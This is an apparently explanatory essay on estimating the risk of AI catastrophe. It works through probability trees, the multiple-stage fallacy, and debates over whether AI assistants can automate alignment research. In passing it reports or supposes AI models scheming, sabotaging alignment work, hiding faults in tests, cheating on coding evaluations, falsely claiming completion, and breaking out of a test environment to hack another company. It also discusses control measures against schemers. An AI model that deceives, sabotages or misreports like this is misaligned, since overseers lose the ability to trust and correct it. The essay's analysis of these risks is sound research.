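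When the invented example is rewritten as a series of required successes, the extra risk comes from the requirements beyond alignment. Advanced AI is aligned in 676 of the 1,000 futures, either by default or because researchers succeed. Suppose survival also requires that every other developer adopt the solution and that nobody leak an unsafe system during the ten years. If each of these has an 80% chance (also an invented figure), all three successes happen in 43.3% of futures.

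| | Alignment is enough | Two more successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half of failures end in catastrophe | 16.2% | 28.4% |
| Every failure ends in catastrophe | 32.4% | 56.7% |

The risk rises from 16.2% to 56.7% only with both changes. Someone might accept one and reject the other, for example by agreeing that survival needs all three successes but still expecting people to recover from half of the failures.

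### Two trees for the same world

A tree of successes gives the same risk as a tree of failures if each probability is conditional on the earlier outcomes, because both trees describe the same futures. Suppose that, of the example's 1,000 futures, 100 have a takeover in the first five years after deployment and 62 have one in the next five. Humanity then has a 90% chance of getting through the first period and, if it does, a chance of 838 in 900, or 93.1%, of getting through the second. Multiplying these gives an 83.8% chance of surviving both, so the risk is still 16.2%.

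But the individual probabilities look very different. A total risk of 16.2% requires a probability of about 69% for each of five equally likely steps to catastrophe, or 96.5% for each of five equally likely successes. Many people would feel comfortable saying 69% and reckless saying 96.5%, although both imply the same total risk.

The 7.8% and 92.2% figures conflict only if each list is supposed to be the only route to its outcome. If the five steps would together cause a catastrophe, 7.8% is the minimum risk, since catastrophe could also happen in some other way. If the five successes would together secure survival, 92.2% is the maximum risk, since humanity might survive without all of them. The true risk could be anywhere in between.

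A tree can also mix the two structures. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) treats one step, AI quickly outperforming humans in science and engineering, as disjunctive, because any of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, might be enough. If there were three such advantages, each with an independent 50% chance of being enough, the step would have an 87.5% chance of happening. That step could still be one of several that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur.

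### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them tends to produce a misleadingly low answer. He identifies three mistakes in this method.

- People fail to condition each stage on the earlier ones. Even those who know the rule rarely change their minds enough when they only *imagine* that several surprising things have happened.
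- They leave out other routes to the same outcome.
- They prefer probabilities near the middle of the range, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 75%. A candidate who passes four such stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the later stages deserved higher probabilities than the early ones. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later reference page on the idea, notes that the last stage, a fight at the party convention, turned out to be unnecessary because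 Trump had already won enough delegates.

This example clearly illustrates the mistakes, but it's weak evidence of how often people make them. Yudkowsky chose a forecast that had already started to look bad, and the example doesn't include forecasters who correctly gave other candidates a low chance.

Soares makes the same criticism of Carlsmith. He says that when people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, their answers drift towards 50% and the total moves towards 1 in 2ⁿ for *n* steps. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that the structure of the argument produced most of it. Carlsmith's three-step version gives a similar total, which is weak evidence against this, since drift towards 50% would have made it about eight times higher than the six-step total.

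A chain of premises leading to catastrophe can also give a high probability. Soares assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to Carlsmith's three premises, which multiply to 77%. Little of their disagreement is about when advanced AI will arrive, because without the first premise Soares's estimate is 90% and Carlsmith's is 7%. When Soares tried the six-step version, his total fell to 69%, which he took as a sign that he was making the same mistake himself.

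### Testing a published chain

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is a good test case. It defines transformative AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a human, and breaks its arrival by 2043 into a series of necessary steps. The probabilities assigned to the steps range from 16% to 95% and multiply to 0.4%.

They avoid the simplest version of the first mistake, because they estimate each probability assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. It is harder to tell whether they raised the later probabilities enough. If several difficult requirements had already been met on such a short schedule, progress would presumably be much faster than they expect, and the remaining requirements might be easier to meet too.

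Whether the estimate misses other routes depends on how someone uses it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI so demandingly that every step may well be necessary for it, and they say their standard is much higher than "cheap but uneven" AGI. But a catastrophe does not require every step, because an AI system could be dangerous without doing nearly every job cheaply. Anyone who treated 0.4% as a ceiling on the risk of AI catastrophe by 2043 would therefore make the second mistake Yudkowsky describes.

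The third mistake is the hardest to rule out. Even if the step with the lowest probability, 16%, were certain, the total would rise only to 2.5%. The rest of the reduction comes from smaller doubts about the other steps. Those doubts could all be reasonable or all be a little too large, and readers can't tell which from the total alone.

### In defence of explicit chains

Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's chain of probabilities for whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones, could see only one plausible main route to revival, and had wanted cryonics to work. But he admitted that people find it very hard to imagine several surprises and adjust fully to them, which he said was a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

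Kaufman's first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for unlisted reasons. A reader pointed out this error, which nobody could have found in a single overall guess, and Kaufman corrected it.

Kaufman adds that businesses routinely use such chains to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website and then buying something. He thinks this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. But businesses can measure each step in large numbers of past customers, which nobody can do for the steps to an AI catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments are a closer comparison. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in one such tournament, the Good Judgment Project, recalled that the top forecasters used such chains all the time.

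Carlsmith replies to Soares that some outcomes do require several things to all happen, and that their probability should be low. For example, someone is very unlikely to win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He thinks a good argument has as many steps as the subject requires, and that if one underlying cause links several steps, it should become a premise of its own. He doubts that his premises miss much of the danger, and doesn't think that routes outside them account for more than about half of the total risk. If he is right, including those routes would at most double his estimate from 5% to 10%, still far from 77%. Most of the gap would have to come from different probabilities for the steps themselves.

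### The same bias in reverse

Listing routes to catastrophe can inflate a risk estimate, just as listing the steps it requires can shrink one. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of mutually exclusive routes, whose probabilities add up. If there are ten such routes, each with a true probability of 2%, the total is 20%. Someone who slightly overestimates each route at 5% gets 50%. In practice, people rarely write out the sum and just say that the case for an outcome is disjunctive, which makes the overestimate harder to see.

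A list of successes can have the same effect. In Soares's illustration, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture is competent. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. He stresses that these are not his own figures. Carlsmith answers that survival doesn't strictly require all three conditions. For instance, a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem.

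A commenter on *P(doom|AGI) is high* takes this objection further. The argument works only if each missing condition is deadly *even if the others hold*. For example, someone would have to show that less than 20 years of preparation is probably fatal even when alignment is fairly easy and competent people are working on it. That requires further assumptions, such as that AI systems will by default have far-reaching goals and little concern for human survival. So the disjunctive case for doom also depends on several claims all being true. The essay's author replied that there may be only two years left, which makes it more plausible that too little preparation would be fatal but doesn't show that the other missing conditions are deadly by themselves.

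The estimate depends heavily on these assumptions. If each missing condition in Soares's illustration is fatal only half the time, independently of the others, the chance of survival is 0.75 × 0.875 × 0.8, or 52.5%. The risk falls from 77.5% to 47.5%, even though the probabilities of the conditions are the same.

Soares concedes in his 2022 essay that the successes on his list are correlated, since a civilisation that can manage one of them is probably better at the others. Adding items to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. The length of the list therefore does little to support his figure of more than 90%, which rests mainly on his judgment that people won't handle AGI much better than they have handled other dangers.

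Soares bases that judgment largely on the COVID-19 pandemic. In his comments on Carlsmith, he predicts that even a disaster costing trillions of dollars won't lead the world to stop research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling, but also points to the strong public reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. Similar reactions could slow AI development even if governments were generally incompetent.

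The workshop participants who examined a software version of Carlsmith's model thought its structure was biased towards optimism, because survival follows if any one step towards catastrophe fails. They thought a chain of successes was biased towards pessimism, and wanted to balance the two. One way to start is to ask the same person for both sets of probabilities. Someone who answers 60% to all ten questions in the opening example, and believes that both lists are complete, has to change some answers. Raising one set to about 98% would make the two results agree. So would raising all ten answers to 87%, which puts the risk at 50%.

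## The case that AI assistants can rescue alignment

Models that list the steps to catastrophe, or the successes needed to avoid it, mostly treat alignment as work that humans do. If AI systems could do much of that work before any of them could take over, a model that leaves out their help would overstate the risk.

AI assistants with roughly human ability will probably arrive before systems that could take control from humanity, and developers should find it easier to get honest, useful work out of these assistants. Developers could also run many of them at high speed. If the assistants can work out how to align slightly more capable systems, which then do the same for their successors, humans never have to align a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by themselves.

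### Building the researcher first

Carlsmith's essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) compares two paths to an aligned superintelligence. On the humans-only path, people do all the core alignment research. On the other path, they first build AI systems that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls such a system an alignment MVP, for "minimum viable product".

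He used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking how hard the humans-only path would be, and now thinks that was the wrong question. An aligned superintelligence could do expert alignment research, so it would itself count as an alignment MVP. Building some alignment MVP therefore can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence without AI help. It might be easier, because people might be able to build a trustworthy AI researcher but not a trustworthy superintelligence on their own, and then only the path with assistants would work.

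In the basic formula's terms, this is an argument that s1 is at least as high as s0. It's convincing as a claim about what is possible, but s1 and s0 are probabilities of solving alignment *in time*, and building assistants takes time too. To adapt an example of Carlsmith's, inventing a robot to fold your laundry would take longer than folding it yourself. He thinks building an assistant first makes sense when a task is hard to do alone, the assistant would help a lot, and the assistant is much easier to build than the final product. People disagree most about the last condition. Safely automating expert research might already involve nearly all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence. Carlsmith doubts this, because he expects superintelligent abilities to create additional problems.

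He also expects any AI system capable of causing a loss of control to be capable of expert alignment research, partly because a rogue system would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. So somebody will probably have systems good enough to serve as assistants for at least some time before a takeover. People might have years to use them if automated AI research mainly multiplies the number of human-level systems, but dangerous systems could follow within months if it mainly makes each system smarter.

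### Each generation aligns the next

Joshua Clymer's *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Clymer finds AI takeover plausible, but thinks the book's arguments are compatible with any probability between 10% and 90%. He tells two stories in which superintelligence ends up aligned.

In the first, developers create AI agents that resemble copies of the most competent and trustworthy people alive, and that would be safe even with unlimited power. Developers then run perhaps 10,000 of them at ten times human speed, which gives 100,000 researcher-years of work per calendar year. Clymer thinks a few months of this would far exceed everything the field has done so far. But more agents can't fully make up for a lack of time, because some research has to be done in sequence. In three months, each agent would have only two and a half years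 to think. Clymer accepts that this could matter, and suggests that the agents might help arrange a short pause.

His second story requires much less trust. He says most humans wouldn't be safe with unlimited power, so he doesn't want the plan to depend on AI systems that would be. Developers start with agents that reliably follow instructions on machine-learning research tasks that would take a human expert, say, 12 months. They ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks. That system then builds one that people can trust with work in other fields, such as diplomacy. After many rounds, the latest systems might be safe with powers that would have been dangerous to give the first ones.

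An agent limited to 12-month tasks would have to judge work beyond its ability. Clymer suggests having many such agents grade each piece of work together. The agents could also collect hard forecasting questions from historical records, withhold the answers, and use the questions to train a system that forecasts better than they do. The plan works only if building a trustworthy system for 24-month tasks is itself a task of 12 months or less.

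Even small steps carry some risk. If the process takes ten rounds and each has an independent 95% chance of preserving alignment, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Clymer hopes the rounds aren't independent. He imagines a "basin of instruction following", in which a partly aligned system builds a better aligned one, so that the process tends to correct itself. Most of the risk would then come from failing to get the first generation right.

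Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that no first generation of AI assistants would be suitable, because a merely human-level AI couldn't solve alignment and one clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust. Clymer replies that agents trusted only with one-year research tasks would be enough, since thousands of them together could outdo any human genius. He sees no reason to be confident that a system trained to follow instructions on such tasks would disobey them on similar ones, though he concedes it might.

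The basic formula narrows this dispute, because A and s1 apply only to futures in which alignment didn't come by default. Clymer is hopeful partly because present models follow instructions well in situations unlike their training. If that remained true all the way to superintelligence, alignment would have come by default and assistants wouldn't need to rescue it. Assistants can rescue alignment only if developers can make them trustworthy using methods that fail on later, more capable systems.

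There are reasons to expect such a gap. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that AI systems may become gradually less aligned as they approach superintelligence, because they will pursue goals more independently, scheme more coherently, have more options that their training never covered, and be smart enough to draw strange conclusions from what they learned. Systems at the level of top human experts would be partly misaligned, but perhaps not so much that they work against people all the time.

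### Starting with research that people can check

Assistants can't help much if nobody can tell their good research from their bad research. Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of evaluating research depends heavily on its type. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters its users. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science. No single number measures its quality, but researchers can test an interpretation with another experiment and can sometimes check a claim by formal proof. He calls the experimental part of this work empirical alignment research.

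Conceptual alignment research is harder to judge because people have to evaluate it mostly by thinking and arguing about it. It includes working out how advanced AI might become dangerous, devising an overall strategy and making the case that a particular system is safe. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy and futurism, where experts have persistently disagreed.

He therefore proposes automating empirical and formally checkable research first, then using it to help with the rest. Large numbers of automated researchers could test ways for AI systems to help humans evaluate difficult work, such as by breaking it into smaller pieces or debating its flaws. They could also study the internal workings of models and look for signs of scheming, in which a system pretends to be aligned while pursuing power.

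These experiments matter for conceptual work because people can judge research by examining either the result or whoever produced it. A scientist may trust a colleague's judgment on a question that no experiment can settle, partly because she has good evidence that he is honestly trying to get it right. Carlsmith hopes empirical research could provide similar evidence about AI systems by showing when honest work on problems people can check carries over to problems they can't.

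This plan is circular if building trustworthy assistants first requires conceptual breakthroughs that humans can't make without the assistants' help. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that no such breakthroughs are necessary, and that a great deal of work like today's experiments would be enough. Companies will also want ways to evaluate the research that AIs do in biology and other sciences, and he expects some of these methods to help with alignment. The methods might come too late, though, if companies automate research on AI itself first.

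AI assistants could reduce the risk even if they fail to solve alignment. They might produce evidence of danger that persuades governments to slow down, or find and fix security holes before a misaligned system can exploit them. Either would lower h. In the invented example, 144 of the 1,000 futures have assistants but no solution to alignment. If assistants lowered h from 0.5 to 0.4 in those futures, the total risk would fall from 16.2% to 14.8%.

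### What has to be true for assistants to be available

Carlsmith's list of ways automation can fail suggests splitting A, the chance that assistants are available, into four conditions. The table gives each condition an invented probability of 85%, assuming that alignment didn't come by default and that the earlier conditions in the table hold.

| Condition | How it could fail | Probability | Product so far |
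|---|---|---|---|
| Capable enough | AI systems can't do the alignment research that matters most | 85% | 85% |
| Early enough | They become able to do it only when dangerous systems are about to arrive or already have | 85% | 72% |
| Cooperative enough | They sabotage the research, hold back their best work or cheat on evaluations | 85% | 61% |
| Enough compute and time | Developers use their computers for other work, or don't wait for the results | 85% | 52% |

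Someone might feel confident about each condition and still have to put A at only 52%. In the example, lowering A from 60% to 52% raises the risk from 16.2% to 17.0%. If the chance of cooperation were 50% instead of 85%, A would fall to 31% and the risk would rise to 19.3%.

The conditions affect one another, because more capable assistants would arrive later, which leaves less time to use them. *Distillation of the AI 2040 alignment roadmap* discusses the least capable AI to which people could hand over primary responsibility for alignment research. (An alignment MVP doesn't require such a handoff, because people could go on supervising it.) If that research includes conceptual questions that are hard to verify, and AI systems are comparatively bad at them, the systems may become capable enough for a handoff only after they have sped up AI development enormously. Someone who is sure that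 capable assistants will arrive eventually might still think they are unlikely to arrive early enough.

Researchers could get AI assistants to cooperate in more than one way, which makes cooperation a less demanding requirement. Carlsmith thinks early research systems might not scheme at all, especially if they resemble the models of 2025, which he considered very unlikely to be scheming. If the systems would otherwise scheme, researchers might detect and prevent it. As a last resort, researchers could get useful work even from schemers by checking the work rigorously and blocking any means of escape. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and would use it only until people had learned enough to rule out scheming in later systems.

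If each of these three approaches had an independent 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. The true figure is probably lower, because an AI that is very good at deception would be harder to detect and to supervise. Still, *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends plans that work even if some of their parts fail, and that advice applies here. The paper gives Google's approach as a partial example. Google first tries to keep its models from pursuing misaligned goals, then tries to limit the harm if that fails.

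AI systems can also be uncooperative without scheming. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses a recent case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Similar behaviour in a research assistant would be worrying even if the assistant had no long-term plan to gain power.

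The fourth condition depends most directly on people's choices. An AI company with excellent assistants might give them little computing power, or keep developing more capable systems while the alignment work is unfinished. Carlsmith's answer is simply that developers would need to invest the money, staff and computing power, and hold back more capable systems to give the work enough time.

Using this breakdown correctly means not counting the same problem twice. If A already requires enough time, s1 should be the success rate among researchers who have enough time, which may be considerably higher than the rate among everyone with access to assistants. If no amount of human-level research could solve alignment, that should lower s1 but not A.

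Multiplying four probabilities also risks the multiple-stage fallacy. The last 85% may be too low, because a company that has worked hard to make its assistants cooperative is probably more willing than most to give them computers and time. The conditions also have no natural cut-off points. "Enough" time might mean enough to improve the odds a little or enough to solve the whole problem, and a single value of A doesn't distinguish between the two.

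### How much help, and for how long

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) treats safety effort as a matter of degree and describes five situations in descending order of political will for safety.

| Plan | Who supports the effort | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, through strong international cooperation | About ten years of extensive safety work and slow, controlled AI progress |
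| B | The US government | One to three years of focused safety work |
| C | A leading AI company, which uses up its own lead over competitors | Two to nine months of work towards a quick and perhaps makeshift handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company that is otherwise barely interested | Limited computing power for getting research out of AI systems and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost no dedicated safety work, so the priority is to build political will |

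Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The overall risk is an average across the five plans, weighted by how likely each one is. If, for illustration, only Plans A and E were possible and equally likely, the overall risk would be 41%. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 6.8 points, whatever the weights.

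The 68-point gap isn't an estimate of the assistance effect, because Plan A also gives human researchers more time and slows AI development, which would help even without assistants. A lack of assistants alone can't explain the 75% risk under Plan E. In the invented example, the risk would be only 30% even if researchers never solved alignment, because ordinary training succeeds 40% of the time and half of the failures do no lasting damage. For the basic formula to give 75% under Plan E, D can be at most 25%, even if every failure ends in takeover.

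Plan A carries low risk, but it needs so much political will that it isn't the best plan to work on. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies have the most influence.

The invented example can also allow for different amounts of help. Researchers have assistants in 360 of its 1,000 futures and succeed in 60% of those. Suppose this 60% is the average of three equally common cases.

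| How long researchers can use the assistants | Futures | Success rate (invented) | Alignment solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks | 120 | 40% | 48 |
| Months | 120 | 60% | 72 |
| Years | 120 | 80% | 96 |

The total is still 216 successes, and the risk is still 16.2%. But the risk would be 19.8% if researchers had only weeks in all 360 futures, and 12.6% if they had years in all of them. That is a difference of 7.2 points with A still at 0.6, whereas having assistants at all lowered the risk by only 6.3 points in the original example. Someone who wants to reduce the risk might therefore do more by giving researchers more time with their assistants than by making sure assistants exist.

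Kokotajlo holds a version of this view. In 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, published a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down. The group also calls its scenario Plan A, though its list of plans differs from Greenblatt's. In Alexander's description, countries stop at AI systems about as capable as top human experts and spend roughly ten years using them to solve alignment and other problems. They keep the systems in heavily guarded data centres, first use them to help make AI more trustworthy, and only then devote tens of billions of researcher-years to the full problem.

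In a reply to readers of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a contributor to the scenario admits that making AI systems competent at philosophy may be very difficult, but hopes that many people will make progress on it during the years when they have human-level AI. A company following Greenblatt's Plan C would have at most nine months to do so.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says that even a decade would probably be too short for humans working alone to solve alignment. He thinks a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a human, could plausibly succeed within a few years. But he considers three months far too short, even with expert AI help. At 100 times human speed, each AI researcher could do 25 years of thinking in three months, but faster thinking doesn't remove every delay. Developers may have to stop several times to change a system's design and retrain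 it. Safety measures can also slow training, and a misaligned system may hide its faults during tests.

If "a few years" means three, Kokotajlo's billion researchers would do 300 billion researcher-years of thinking. Clymer's 10,000 would do 25,000 researcher-years in three months, one twelve-millionth as much. The basic formula would count both as futures with assistants available, so Kokotajlo and Clymer could agree on A and still give very different values for s1 because they imagine very different amounts of help.

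The AI Futures Project gives its Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens. He thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. If every other path carried a 50% risk of catastrophe, the overall risk would be 43% with a 20% chance of Plan A, and 48% with a 5% chance. He thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time and AI help, but doesn't expect people to solve it in time.

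## The case that assistants fail when they are most needed

AI assistants can make the difference to alignment only in futures where ordinary training fails to produce it, and that training has probably shaped the assistants too. They may therefore be least willing to help when researchers most need them. Even willing assistants could do harm if their research is convincing but mistaken, because developers might then deploy a system they would otherwise have held back.

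### Assistants that share the problem

So far the invented example has put A, the chance that able and willing assistants arrive in time, at 0.6 whether or not alignment comes by default. Suppose instead that 0.6 is an average over all futures, and that assistants are 90% likely to be available when alignment does come by default. Default alignment has a 0.4 chance, so the law of total probability gives

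0.6 = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × P(A | not D)

and P(A | not D) comes to 0.4. The formula needs this lower number, because it uses A only in futures without default alignment:

P(catastrophe) = 0.6 × [1 − (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.25)] × 0.5 = 0.183

The risk rises from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers still have assistants in 600 of 1,000 futures, but in 360 of those ordinary training works and the assistants aren't needed. The number of futures where training fails and researchers have assistants drops from 360 to 240, so assistance now lowers the risk by 4.2 percentage points instead of 6.3.

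This correction can raise the risk to at most 19.0%. With a 0.6 overall probability of having assistants, we would still have a one-in-three chance of having them in futures without default alignment, even if we were certain to have them in futures with it.

Assistants that only pretend to help could raise the risk further. The definition of A excludes them, so the formula treats those futures as if researchers were working alone, but sabotage could leave the researchers worse off than that. Suppose assistants sabotage the work in 120 of the 360 futures that have neither default alignment nor willing assistants, cutting the success rate in those 120 from 25% to 10%. The risk then rises from 18.3% to 19.2%.

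Catching sabotage also takes better checks than catching honest mistakes. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's work. A manager who worries that the employee wants the company to fail should apply a different standard from one who worries about carelessness. Scientists have a good record of judging one another's research in physics and biology, but they have rarely had to check it for deliberate sabotage.

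The strength of the link between A and D depends on why default alignment would fail. If training goes wrong only as systems approach superintelligence, the earlier assistants could be nearly as trustworthy in the bad futures as in the good ones, and the original 16.2% is about right. If training gives systems the wrong goals well before that, 0.4 may be too high.

Carlsmith has met people who hold a strong form of the second view. They expect any AI that can do science at the level of top humans to scheme by default, either because such work takes long-term planning or because an AI that capable would start asking itself what it really wants. Carlsmith doubts this, because a research field can have a distant goal without every contributor having one, and an assistant might work on limited tasks with short-term targets. He also points out that the view implies strong predictions about how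 much science people can get out of AIs that aren't scheming. Each good piece of research from such an AI is evidence against the view, if somebody can tell that the AI isn't scheming.

### Convincing research that is wrong

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could end in disaster even if the assistants are not scheming. They begin with a plan much like the one in which each generation of AI helps align the next. Agent 0 and human researchers study Agent 1, then Agent 1 and the humans study Agent 2, and so on. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the agent and use it in the following round.

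Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on one way the plan can fail, in which a safety assessment looks compelling but contains an error nobody notices. They set aside two others. An agent could sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next agent, in which case everyone would at least know the plan had failed.

They expect such errors because alignment research includes many tasks with no clear test of success. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, since experts can agree on whether the proof is right. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because it is hard to say exactly what makes the answer correct, but people still judge it reliably. For some fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues call these tasks hard to supervise, and think that a safety assessment depends on at least two of them.

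One task is deciding what the measurements mean. Researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious damage and see whether it does, so they have to test its honesty in artificial settings, examine its internal workings or experiment on weaker models. They then have to judge how well the results apply to the system they want to deploy. The other task is combining many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

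Humans make mistakes on these tasks too. But Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers would find an AI's mistakes harder to catch:

- Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that humans miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is taking a test.
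- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so many of them may make the same mistake.
- They can produce far more research than humans can carefully review.
- Their solutions may eventually rest on ideas that no human can follow.

Bowkis and colleagues cite some evidence that models will pass off bad work as good. In developers' own evaluations of two 2026 models on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The developers spotted this deception, so the figures aren't evidence that it is hard to spot, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many such errors are fairly easy to catch at present. They predict that this will get worse, which is plausible but not yet shown, and they don't estimate how often an undetected error would lead to a wrong assessment.

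### How ten good papers can mislead

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an agent has written ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor isn't scheming. Together the papers are very reassuring if they are independent, but if they all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, they may all be wrong for the same reason.

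To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose researchers initially put the probability that the new agent is scheming at 50%. An agent that isn't scheming always passes the test in each paper, and one that is scheming passes half the time. A schemer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten independent tests, so after ten passes the researchers put the probability of scheming at about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten tests depend on one theory, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, a schemer passes every test. The chance that a schemer passes all ten is then just over 20%, and the correct estimate of the probability of scheming is about 17%. Ninety more papers based on the same theory would hardly change that estimate.

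Researchers can see some of these connections, such as when two papers use the same method to look inside a model. Others may be hidden, and the connections can also change. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every earlier result that depends on agents being unable to do this becomes unreliable at once. Reading only the few most important papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but if an agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its choice.

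In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and physicists gave the idea up after new experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. The error did no great harm in the meantime. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone corrects the mistake. Carlsmith draws the same contrast with research that aims to make AI more capable, where a bad idea leads to a failed training run and the researchers try again.

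### Teaching assistants to judge evidence

Bowkis and colleagues argue that more human feedback won't fix this, because people approve wrong answers on tasks that are hard to supervise. They see two other ways to train agents for such work but think both have serious unsolved problems.

One approach is to train agents on a related task that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over to the harder one. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and in the process learn enough about what makes models honest to design a better test. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent learns to predict a misleading score. Researchers also can't measure whether the skill has carried over unless they can judge the harder task.

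The alternative is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people evaluate difficult work, for instance by breaking it into smaller questions. Some of those questions will still require judgment, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. Even if people answer each question well, existing methods don't cover how to combine the answers when the uncertainties are connected. In the example of the ten papers, a judge could assess each one correctly and still arrive at 0.1%.

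Bowkis and colleagues therefore mostly propose research. Some of it would test agents on problems that someone can already answer. For example, agents could continue real research projects that were finished after the agents' training data ends, or help non-experts with questions that only experts can judge. Other tests would measure whether agents can forecast connected events well. In another experiment, one team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team, with AI help, would try to find them. This would give a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers miss, which the argument needs more than any other number.

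They also suggest that agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Researchers would score the new studies by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. People would then have fewer results to check and fewer connections between them to understand.

### More solutions and more risk

The basic formula assumes that developers deploy the system even if researchers have failed to align it. If researchers sometimes realise that they have failed, and developers then hold the system back, there are three possible outcomes: researchers succeed, they fail and realise it, or they fail without realising it. In that case, assistants can make both a solution and a catastrophe more likely.

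The table replaces the example's earlier success rates with invented probabilities for futures in which alignment did not come by default. The last column still assumes that the chance of default alignment is 0.4 and that half of the misaligned systems developers deploy cause a catastrophe.

| | Solved | Recognised as unsolved and held back | Deployed misaligned | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
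| Researchers alone | 25% | 40% | 35% | 10.5% |
| Researchers with assistants | 45% | 10% | 45% | 13.5% |

Assistants raise the success rate here by 20 percentage points, and they also raise the risk by three points. Researchers working alone fail more often, but in more than half of those cases they know they have failed. When researchers with assistants fail, they usually believe they have succeeded. With the same two success rates, the basic formula would give a lower risk with assistants, 16.5% instead of 22.5%.

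The formula needs one more quantity to tell these cases apart. If s is the success rate and r is the share of failures that researchers recognise in time, then

Chance of deploying a misaligned system = (1 − s) × (1 − r)

Researchers in the table recognise 53% of their failures when they work alone and 18% when they have assistants. With a success rate of 45%, they would have to recognise at least 36% for assistants to do no harm. The full calculation uses this product for each branch of the tree:

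P(catastrophe) = (1 − D) × [A × (1 − s1) × (1 − r1) + (1 − A) × (1 − s0) × (1 − r0)] × h

Setting r1 and r0 to zero gives back the basic formula. With the table's numbers, making assistants more available raises the risk, from 11.7% when A is 0.4 to 12.3% when A is 0.6.

Assistants would not necessarily make failures harder to recognise, and they might instead uncover evidence of danger. If assistants helped researchers recognise 60% of failures and the success rate stayed at 45%, the risk would be 6.6%, less than half of 13.5%.

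The table also assumes that a system never causes a catastrophe if its developers hold it back. But a competitor might deploy something similar, or the developers might lose patience. Suppose some fraction of the held-back cases end in catastrophe anyway. This raises the risk more for researchers working without assistants, because they hold back four times as many systems. Once the fraction passes one in six, assistants lower the overall risk again. At one in four, the risk is 16.5% without assistants and 15.0% with them. Someone who expects every pause to end within months has less reason to worry about false assurance, because recognising a failure wouldn't have prevented much.

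### Who checks the first assistant?

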